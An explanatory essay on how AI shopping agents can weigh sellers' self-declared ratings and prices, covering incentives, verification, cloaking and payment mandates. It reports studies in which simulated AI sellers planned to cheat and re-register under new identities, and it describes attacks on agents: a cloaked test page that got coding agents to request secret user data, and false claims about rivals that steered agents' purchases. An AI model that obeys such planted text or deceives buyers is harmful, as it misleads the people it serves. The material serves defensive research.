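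If shopping agents began to buy from any shop that declared a 4.8 rating, the remaining bad shops would have good reason to declare it too. Suppose they all did, while a tenth of the good shops kept honestly reporting a lower rating. The chance that a shop declaring a 4.8 was good would then be 0.63/0.93, or 67.7%. That is less than the 70% for shops in general, so the claim would have become slight evidence against the shop.

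Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for choosing a rule when the costs of changing have a simple structure, as they do with books. For costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption in computer science, it is also intractable to find a rule that no small change would improve. A designer of shopping agents therefore can't expect to calculate a perfect weight for every field.

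A decision-maker who can only adjust the decision rule will usually give little weight to a field that is easy to fake. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds the option of checking some of the claims and penalising the false ones. In its example, a loan applicant can reach the required score by earning a credential, at a cost of 0.6, or by inventing assets, at a cost of 0.2. Being caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off than being accepted.

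If the lender detects 5% of invented assets, the expected cost of lying is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, and the applicant lies. If it detects 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead. Once lying is no longer worthwhile, the lender can give weight to declared assets again. Google's penalty for false review markup fits this model badly, because a shop with no genuine stars lost only its false ones.

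Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the best amount of checking is just enough to deter cheating, because checks sometimes flag honest people. They also show that someone concerned with everybody's welfare would prefer frequent checks with mild penalties, while a firm that isn't harmed by false accusations will prefer rare checks with harsh ones. A marketplace that bans sellers on thin evidence may be doing what such a firm would do.

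### What to do with each field

These results suggest treating a seller's fields differently, according to what a lie would cost the seller and who could catch it:

| Field | What the agent should do with the seller's value | If the value is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Price, delivery charge | Accept it for the shortlist, confirm it at checkout, and compare again if it has changed | Leave the product out |
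| Stock | Accept it, and confirm it when ordering | Ask the shop's order system |
| Capacity, wattage, product number | Look it up with the maker or a registry | Look it up, or assume an unfavourable value |
| Returns, guarantee | Look up the full terms and who would enforce them | Assume only what the law requires |
| Rating and review count held by the shop | Discount heavily, and count once however often it appears | Treat as neutral if the shop is new |
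| "Best in class", "A popular choice" | Ignore | Ignore |

Discounting a rating means giving it a likelihood ratio close to 1, as in the worked example. A marketplace's rating deserves more weight, but the agent should get it from the marketplace. A 4.8-star marketplace rating listed in a shop's own feed is still the shop's claim. Kawada and Kellis found that models give extra weight to a message's stated source, so an agent may need software to enforce this distinction.

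"Best in class" deserves no weight because any shop can say it without risk. The price-equivalent experiments showed that models don't ignore such phrases by default.

A check is worth making only if its result could change the agent's decision. If 99% of shops were good, the marketplace check in the example would be worth nothing, because even a shop that failed it would have a 92% chance of being good and the agent would still buy. Checks matter most when the agent is in real doubt and a mistake would be expensive, so it makes sense to save them for the few products on the shortlist.

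The policy is inferred from theory, and none of these studies tested it on shopping agents. The designer also has to judge how much a rating is worth, since ratings can range from nearly worthless to fairly reliable depending on the group of shops.

### Honest shops with no record

The most serious objection to discounting ratings is that it hurts honest new shops. A new kettle shop may have 41 genuine reviews on its own site and none on a marketplace. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti accept that giving less weight to an easily faked field harms the honest people the field would have helped.

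But if the agent believes the ratings, then at 72.4% its user loses €2.07 per purchase on average, and more than a quarter of the purchases go to bad shops. The agent would be making its user pay to support new businesses without asking first.

Treating a missing marketplace rating as neutral is fairer, but it doesn't get the new shop a sale, because the agent's estimate only returns to 70%, where buying loses €4 on average. Reducing the loss from a bad purchase would help, since at 70% buying becomes worthwhile once that loss falls below €46.67. If a marketplace or card company guaranteed refunds that cut the loss to €20, the user would gain €8 per purchase on average, even with no evidence about the shop.

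The 70% may also be too high for new shops, because some of them belong to sellers who cheated before under other names. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulates this problem in a market where one deceptive operator runs several seller identities, each with its own reputation based on its last ten votes. With the loss cut to €20, an agent could still reasonably buy as long as at least half of the new shops were good.

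The objection is right about who gets hurt, but believing unverified ratings is a poor remedy. Refund guarantees and quick, cheap checks would help honest newcomers more than believing their ratings would, while giving dishonest ones much less help.

### Unknown and changing numbers

A second objection is that nobody knows how many bad shops declare a 4.8. The figures of 70%, 90% and 80% are invented, and an agent that used wrong guesses would get a precise but meaningless answer.

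Rough figures are often enough for this decision. With the other numbers unchanged, the shop's own 4.8 turns a refusal into a purchase only if between 72.7% and 75% of shops are good. Below that range the claim is too weak to justify buying, and above it the agent would have bought anyway. The marketplace rating is much less sensitive to the exact figures. If 30% of bad shops could obtain it instead of 10%, the check would still be worth €7.20. The agent would be right to buy from a shop that passed as long as fewer than 70% of bad shops could obtain the rating.

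Hardt and colleagues found something similar with real data on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They had to guess how hard it would be for spammers to change their messages. Their method beat a standard classifier that didn't account for gaming, even when the guess was well off and there was only a little gaming.

The numbers will also change as sellers adapt. Spence described this as a loop in which employers see how their hires perform, then revise their beliefs and offers, which changes what the next applicants do. A person who buys one kettle every few years can't learn this way, but the company that runs the agent could if it recorded refunds and complaints and checked a random sample of claims.

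Ebrahimi and Franceschetti calculated how quickly a firm could learn where to check. In the simplest cases, its total losses from mistakes grow with the square root of the number of decisions, so its average loss per decision would be about a tenth as large after 10,000 decisions as after 100. In harder cases, it would be about a fifth as large. This assumes that the gains from cheating follow a stable pattern, which would not hold if sellers kept finding new tricks.

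AI systems that sell could change the numbers faster, and not always as the theory predicts. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that AI agents bargaining with each other did not exploit private information in the way game theory predicts. But a small model, Qwen3-8B, bargained better and less honestly after it was trained to get better deals.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), AI experts sold treatments to customers who couldn't judge what they needed. Theory predicts that the experts will show their honesty by adding the same markup to every treatment, which leaves them no reason to recommend the wrong one. Of the four versions of the model, only the one told to act in its own interest set equal markups. An agent that has learned how often human sellers lie may therefore need to relearn how far to trust sellers' claims when software starts writing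 them.

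## Which search-engine defences work for AI agents

Search engines could rarely tell whether a publisher's metadata was true, so they used indirect defences, such as ignoring a field or penalising sites that abused it. These defences suited companies that read billions of pages, revisited them for years and showed the results to people who might notice a mistake. They suit a shopping agent less well, because it may read only a few pages once before paying.

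### Ignoring a field

Search engines defeated keyword stuffing by ignoring the keywords tag, and lost little by doing so. An AI company can do the same with sellers' own ratings by deleting them from the product feed before it reaches the model. Deleting the field is safer than telling the model to disregard it, since agents in the ACES experiment kept favouring products at the top of the page after being told to disregard position.

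A web page is harder to clean, because the shop can also put its rating in a sentence. The agent could ignore all the seller's free text, but that can make its choices worse. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested this approach in *Standing, Not Truth*, using agents that choose software packages from descriptions written by the packages' publishers. Deleting the descriptions stopped all 72 attacks, but it also changed 12.7% of honest choices with one model and 21.0% with another. The researchers read seven of the changed choices in a smaller sample and judged six worse.

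An agent can't ignore prices, because it needs them to compare offers or keep to a budget. Even honest shops often don't give a usable price. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) assessed 330 merchants with online stores and could determine the full cost of a purchase at only 18. One resort in a separate part of the study gave a nightly rate but didn't mention tax, so an agent with a fixed budget couldn't tell whether it could afford the stay.

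### Matching the visible page

Google requires a page's markup to match what visitors can see, and it can enforce this rule because it reads both the markup and the page. An agent that receives the full HTML could do the same with a short program that discards any JSON-LD value missing from the visible text, such as a 4.8 rating that the shop's page doesn't show. The program would also discard some true facts, such as a product number that the shop doesn't display, and it would accept a false rating that appeared in both places.

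The comparison may be impossible if a fetch tool has already reduced the page to plain text.

### Pages that only agents see

The comparison also fails if a site sends agents a different page from the one it sends people. This is called cloaking, and sites once used it to show search engines a more relevant page than visitors got. Search engines could catch it by fetching the page again as an ordinary browser. People who clicked on the result could also see the difference, but an agent's user may see only the agent's answer.

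Agents are easy targets for cloaking because many identify themselves by name and others can be recognised by technical traces. Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, built a test site that showed people ordinary software documentation but showed agents a request for secret information from the user's computer. A coding agent complied when run on each of the three models he tried, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A shop could also cloak its page without giving agents any instructions, by showing people a rating of 3.9 and agents a rating of 4.8. The agents' copy would pass the visible-match check.

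For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), Chen, Chen and Karray fetched pages from 4,705 popular sites in October 2026, using a program that identified itself as either the Chrome browser or an AI agent and was otherwise identical. When the program used the name of ChatGPT's page fetcher, 21.2% of sites refused it and 4.6% sent different content. Most of the differences in content had nothing to do with AI, since 2.9% of sites also sent different content to a bot with an unfamiliar name.

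Only four sites sent AI systems text that was addressed to those systems and not sent to browsers. Three of these cases involved technical documentation. The fourth involved a major news publisher, which sent a bank's sponsored copy to AI systems but not to people or Google's crawler.

Cloaking for AI agents therefore seems rare, but the study could have missed the kind a dishonest shop would use. The researchers acknowledge that their method can miss a changed price or image. They compared hidden text, including image labels and meta tags, but they do not mention JSON-LD in their description. They also couldn't send requests from an AI company's own network addresses, so they would probably have missed a site that cloaked only for verified agents.

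An AI company could use the same method to protect its agents, but simply comparing two copies of a page would raise too many false alarms. Advertisements and headlines change so often that such a comparison flagged 7.2% of sites even when both copies came from Chrome. The researchers cut this to 0.9% by fetching extra copies to learn how much each page normally varied, and still found 97% of the changes they had planted on test pages. A shopping service could compare just the price, rating and returns terms, which should be easier than comparing whole pages.

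Zychlinski suggests that agents disguise their technical traces so that sites can't single them out. Chen and colleagues instead want agents to prove their identity, because sites mostly block agents that can't. Anthropic's real page fetcher loaded 77% of 180 pages that had been blocked for a program merely using its name. An AI company could do both by identifying its agents when they shop and occasionally checking sites unannounced with an ordinary browser.

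### One version for people and machines

The threat of cloaking is another reason to have one version of each page for both people and machines. A shop that has to show its claims to customers risks complaints about false ones, but a separate version for machines may have no human readers.

But shops may gain from writing for agents. In *Structured Linked Data as a Memory Layer for Agent-Orchestrated Retrieval*, Volpini, Raad and colleagues (2026) tested how well an AI system answered questions from different versions of the same material. Its accuracy averaged 3.62 out of 5 with plain web pages, 3.89 with JSON-LD added, and 4.69 with special pages that included a summary, links and instructions for agents. The researchers work for WordLift, which sells structured data services. They drew the special pages and the correct answers from the same database, which they admit may have favoured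 those pages.

Chen and colleagues' cloaking study found that 17% of 6,648 domains had an llms.txt file, which describes a site to language models. About 70 sites used the file to tell models how to describe the site, which of its pages to prefer or which products to recommend. In tests, including these directions raised the share of answers that followed them by 6.9 percentage points. Warning the model that the text was untrusted barely reduced the effect, to 6.7 points. Few customers are likely to open the file, but anyone can, so this isn't cloaking.

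A shared page also loses human readers as more people use agents to shop. Suppose 2,000 people a month visit the kettle page, and one in 500 would notice the wrong capacity and complain. The shop gets four complaints a month. If 95% send an agent instead, the shop gets one complaint every five months. A false rating would attract few complaints in either case.

Requiring a shared page is still worthwhile because it lets a regulator, a rival or a second browser check the same claims that the agent read, though somebody has to do the checking.

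### Comparing independent sources

Links to a page from other sites gave Google useful evidence about it as long as the page's owner couldn't create them. An agent can also look for outside evidence, but it reads only a few pages and may not know who owns them. In the search experiment described earlier, planted pages that seemed independent misled some agents.

Comparison works better when an authoritative source exists, such as the maker's record of a kettle's capacity. *Pramana* (2026) proposes a format in which an agent attaches the value, the unit and the source's address to each measurement it reports. A program can fetch the source again and check that the number matches. This check is useful if the agent cites the maker for the figure of 1.7 litres, but if it cites the shop, the program confirms only that the agent copied the shop's number correctly.

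The comparison must also allow for rounding. Louck and colleagues compared statements about software packages with the dates in the packages' official records. When a statement gave a limit, their program caught all 40 false statements and wrongly flagged one of 40 true ones. When it gave a single approximate date, the program caught 25 of 40 false statements and wrongly flagged 21 of 40 true ones, because it treated a month as an exact day. A similar program might wrongly flag an honest shop that lists a 1.68-litre kettle as 1.7 litres.

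### Choosing who may vouch for a claim

Google's 2019 rule against self-reviews depended only on who controlled the site. An AI company that receives a product feed also knows who sent it, so it could reject sellers' own ratings and get ratings directly from marketplaces that link reviews to orders. This is harder for an agent that reads a web page, because the page may not reliably show who made each claim.

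Louck and colleagues tried to restore that information for software packages. In their attacks, a package's description made a false claim about a rival, such as that its developers had abandoned it. Their program checked whether the publisher was entitled to make claims about the other package, and removed the sentence if not. It didn't check whether the claim was true.

This stopped 130 of 131 attacks that had worked without it, and changed none of 348 honest choices. It worked less well on thirteen other models, where 10.3% of attacks still succeeded after the sentence was removed. The method always lets publishers describe their own products, so it would accept the kettle shop's 4.8 rating. A designer could tighten the rule by accepting ratings only from an approved list of organisations that hold reviews, but Louck and colleagues did not test that version.

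### Defences against hidden instructions

Many defences for AI agents are meant to stop hidden instructions. Louck and colleagues examined twelve published defences and found that none could separate a false claim about a rival from ordinary marketing. Some defences check whether text came from a permitted source, but a seller is allowed to write its own description. Others look for text that has too much influence, but a product description is supposed to influence the choice. Others check whether the agent is doing what the user asked, but an agent asked to buy a kettle can pass this check even if it buys the wrong one.

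Louck and colleagues ran two of the defences on the 131 attacks. AttriGuard, which tests how text affects an agent's actions, stopped seven of them and changed 24 of 348 honest choices. CaMeL, which tracks where data comes from, stopped every attack under its strictest policy, but only by refusing to choose any package. Under two looser policies it stopped none. The researchers had to write CaMeL's policies themselves, and neither system was designed for this problem, so the results do not show that either system fails against hidden instructions.

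Telling the model who made the claim seems like a simpler solution. The researchers tried several versions of this with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite:

| Treatment of the false claim | Attacks that still worked | Honest choices changed |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed to its publisher | 72 of 72 | 6.2% |
| Attributed, with a warning that descriptions are unverified | 51 of 72 | 9.3% |
| Marked as unverified and not to be used for the choice | 3 of 72 | 2.8% |
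| Removed | 0 of 72 | 2.6% |

When the claim was only attributed to its publisher, the model repeated the attribution and still reasoned as if the claim were true. Marking the claim as unusable worked much better, but the model sometimes treated the disclaimer as an official warning about the rival.

False claims can also fail for reasons unrelated to any defence. In a test with Amazon products, the researchers told the agent to choose by star rating, and a seller's attempts to dispute what the ratings meant changed only four of 59 choices. The agent relied on the displayed number, which protects honest sellers from a rival's remarks but also gives sellers more reason to fake their ratings.

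### Penalties

A site that breaks Google's spam policies may rank lower in search results, and an established business can lose visitors it spent years attracting. A penalty deters cheating only if the offender has something valuable to lose and can't easily replace its identity. A single agent can do little to punish a seller beyond refusing to buy. An AI company can ban the seller from its product feed, but the seller may return under another name.

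Suppose the kettle shop's false rating earns it an extra £200 a week, and the AI company takes 20 weeks to discover it. The shop gains £4,000 and can then buy a new web address for perhaps £10. A deposit that the shop would lose if caught could deter it, but the deposit would have to exceed £4,000, or £8,000 if the company caught only half of such shops. An honest new shop might not be able to afford that.

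Sellers run by AI may plan around penalties too. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online market in which GPT-4o played all the buyers and sellers. When customer ratings were the only restraint, the researchers asked sellers about their intentions before they acted. Every seller showed signs of planning to cheat near the end of the game, when a bad rating would no longer matter, and 63.4% showed interest in returning under a new identity. These figures measure intentions rather than actions, and the questions may have prompted some of these answers.

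### History across many pages

A search engine that has crawled a shop's site for years can detect when the shop's rating jumps from 3.9 to 4.8 overnight, or when the same reviews appear under several shop names. An agent that starts a new session for each purchase has no such history. The company that runs the agent could build that history from its search index, its product feeds and records of past purchases.

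Repeat visits can also help separate deliberate differences from chance ones. In the cloaking study, the researchers returned four to five days later to the pages that had differed for AI agents, and 90% of the differences were still there. They also revisited 41 pages that their method had wrongly flagged when comparing two copies from Chrome, and only five showed a difference again. An agent that visited only once could not have told the two kinds of difference apart.

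Comparing a shop's current metadata with older versions can't expose a false rating that the shop has declared since its first day. Refunds and complaints might expose it, if the company running the agent has also saved the product data behind each purchase. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out that the agent's own record may be the only evidence of the terms the agent saw when it decided.

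### Signed payments and credentials

Search engines had less need to prove who authorised a purchase, because searchers usually made their own purchases. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to provide that proof when an agent pays. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) describes version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026.

When the agent puts the £49 kettle in a basket, the shop signs a record of the order with a secret key, so that others can check who signed it and whether anyone has changed it. AP2 identifies the order by a hash, a short code calculated from the record, and puts that hash in two authorisations, a Checkout Mandate for the shop and a Payment Mandate for the payment companies. Nobody can use either authorisation for a different order, because the hashes would not match.

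If the user is present, they see the details on a trusted screen and approve both mandates. Otherwise, the user approves limits in advance, such as a maximum price, and the agent signs the final mandates. The shop and the payment companies check that the purchase is within those limits.

The signed mandates do not cover the product data that led the agent to choose the kettle, so a false 4.8 rating could decide the purchase even if every signature was valid. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) demonstrated this kind of failure with a false claim that a cheaper product had been discontinued and replaced by a more expensive one. The claim succeeded in 73.3% of tests on a Gemini Flash-Lite model, and the resulting orders passed every AP2 check.

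The same researchers also steered agents into requesting another user's payment details or building an order that didn't match what the user had seen. Their proposed defence blocked both attacks with no false alarms, by limiting which payment details the agent could request and comparing the order with the listing. It couldn't block the false claim, because the order matched the listing. Instead, it asks the user to confirm any spending they have not already authorised.

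Signed credentials have a similar limit. *AgentDID* (2026) verifies a credential by checking the issuer's signature and whether anyone has altered the claims. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) says that signing its proposed records "does not convert producer assertions into ground truth". If the kettle shop signs its false rating, the agent can be sure only that the shop made the claim.

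A signature may make a false claim more persuasive. When Louck and colleagues attached valid publisher signatures to software packages, 69 of 72 attacks still worked. In half of the 72 replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

Signatures are much more useful when the signer has reliable evidence. A marketplace could sign a rating calculated from real orders, and the shop could pass it on but could not change 3.9 to 4.8. A laboratory could sign its measurement of the kettle's capacity. The shop's own signature would also help after a sale, because the shop could not deny having made the claim.

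### Claims that a second party can confirm

Online advertising has a simpler way to check some claims. Fraudsters used to sell advertising space by pretending it was on a well-known site. In 2017, the industry body IAB Tech Lab introduced ads.txt, a public file in which a site lists the companies that may sell its advertising space and the account each one uses. If someone offers space on a newspaper's site, a buyer can look for the seller's account in the newspaper's file. An advertising exchange can also publish a list of its sellers, which the buyer can compare with the site's file.

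An ads.txt file is self-declared metadata too, but a fraudster can't add an entry without access to the newspaper's site. An agent could check a shop's claim to be an authorised dealer in the same way if the kettle's maker published a list of its dealers. It could also confirm a marketplace rating if the marketplace published the rating alongside the shop's web address. It couldn't confirm an average rating from reviews that the shop collects itself, because no one else knows the true average.

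### Refunds and warranties

Refunds and warranties make the seller pay when a claim is false. In May 2026, Lei and colleagues used their simulated market to compare ratings alone with ratings plus an optional warranty. Sellers could produce high- or low-quality goods and advertise them as either. An honest seller made $4 on a high-quality item and $1 on a low-quality one. A seller who advertised a low-quality item as high-quality made $6, and the buyer lost $4.

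A seller who offered a warranty on an item advertised as high quality had to set aside $8. The buyer could challenge the claim for $1, and if it was false, the buyer received the $8 and the seller lost $2 overall. If buyers challenge a fraction *p* of false claims, a cheating seller makes 6 − 8*p* dollars on average. Once *p* exceeds 25%, that is less than the $4 an honest seller makes, so buyers don't have to challenge every false claim.

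The table gives averages over five runs of each market:

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Total seller profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Total buyer benefit | $776 | $1,485 |
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Sales of falsely described products | 46 | 14 |

With warranties, false descriptions fell from about 13% of sales to 3%, and both buyers and sellers were better off. The warranties worked less well in another test, where the researchers told sellers they were in a price war. Those markets averaged 8.0 deceptions with warranties and 9.8 without, a small difference given how much the runs varied.

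The simulation used one older model and made cheating easy to prove, because buyers always learned the true quality after purchase and a justified challenge always succeeded. A kettle buyer can't prove that a 4.8 rating was false, so a real-world warranty would have to cover something the buyer can observe, as Grossman suggested. A shop could also put money behind its rating, but only if it let an auditor see its review and order records.

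Card chargebacks, in which the buyer's bank reverses a payment, can help when the kettle never arrives or doesn't match its description, but they are less useful when it is merely disappointing. In *The Infrastructure Problem of Agentic Commerce*, the blogger unujwal proposes that payment companies use their records of disputes, returns and chargebacks to give each merchant a reliability score. This would be better evidence than a shop's own rating, because each entry comes from a real transaction. Merchants could still game the score, though the post claims they couldn't, by buying their own products through friends or opening a new account after too many disputes.

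### Asking the user before paying

An agent can also leave the final decision to its user, but asking about every purchase would take away much of the benefit of having an agent. In *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026), 15 people played shoppers and decided whether an agent should buy a product automatically, ask first or not buy it. Even when the product suited the shopper and nothing seemed wrong, 37 of 63 answers were that the agent should ask first or not buy it.

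The 16 AI models tested were often less cautious. When the product information was missing or contradictory, 60% of the models' purchases went ahead even though the model had noted the problem. The models almost always respected budgets, going ahead in only 0.4% of cases when the price was 20% above the user's stated limit. A spending limit is therefore a useful precaution against a shop that advertises a kettle for £39 and charges £49.

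The researchers then added a separate AI model to check whether the product information answered the user's concern. If it didn't, the agent had to ask the user to confirm the purchase. The check caught every purchase based on inadequate information and required 181 confirmations, compared with 657 if the agent had always asked. People differed in what they would allow, and a simple program could usually predict a person's decisions after learning from 30 to 40 of their earlier ones.

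This check detects missing or conflicting evidence, so a clear but false claim would probably pass, such as a shop's statement that 2,310 customers gave a kettle 4.8 stars when the user wants a highly rated one. Asking the user isn't enough either, because the user may see the same false rating. The agent should therefore tell the user that the rating comes from the shop and that it found no independent confirmation.
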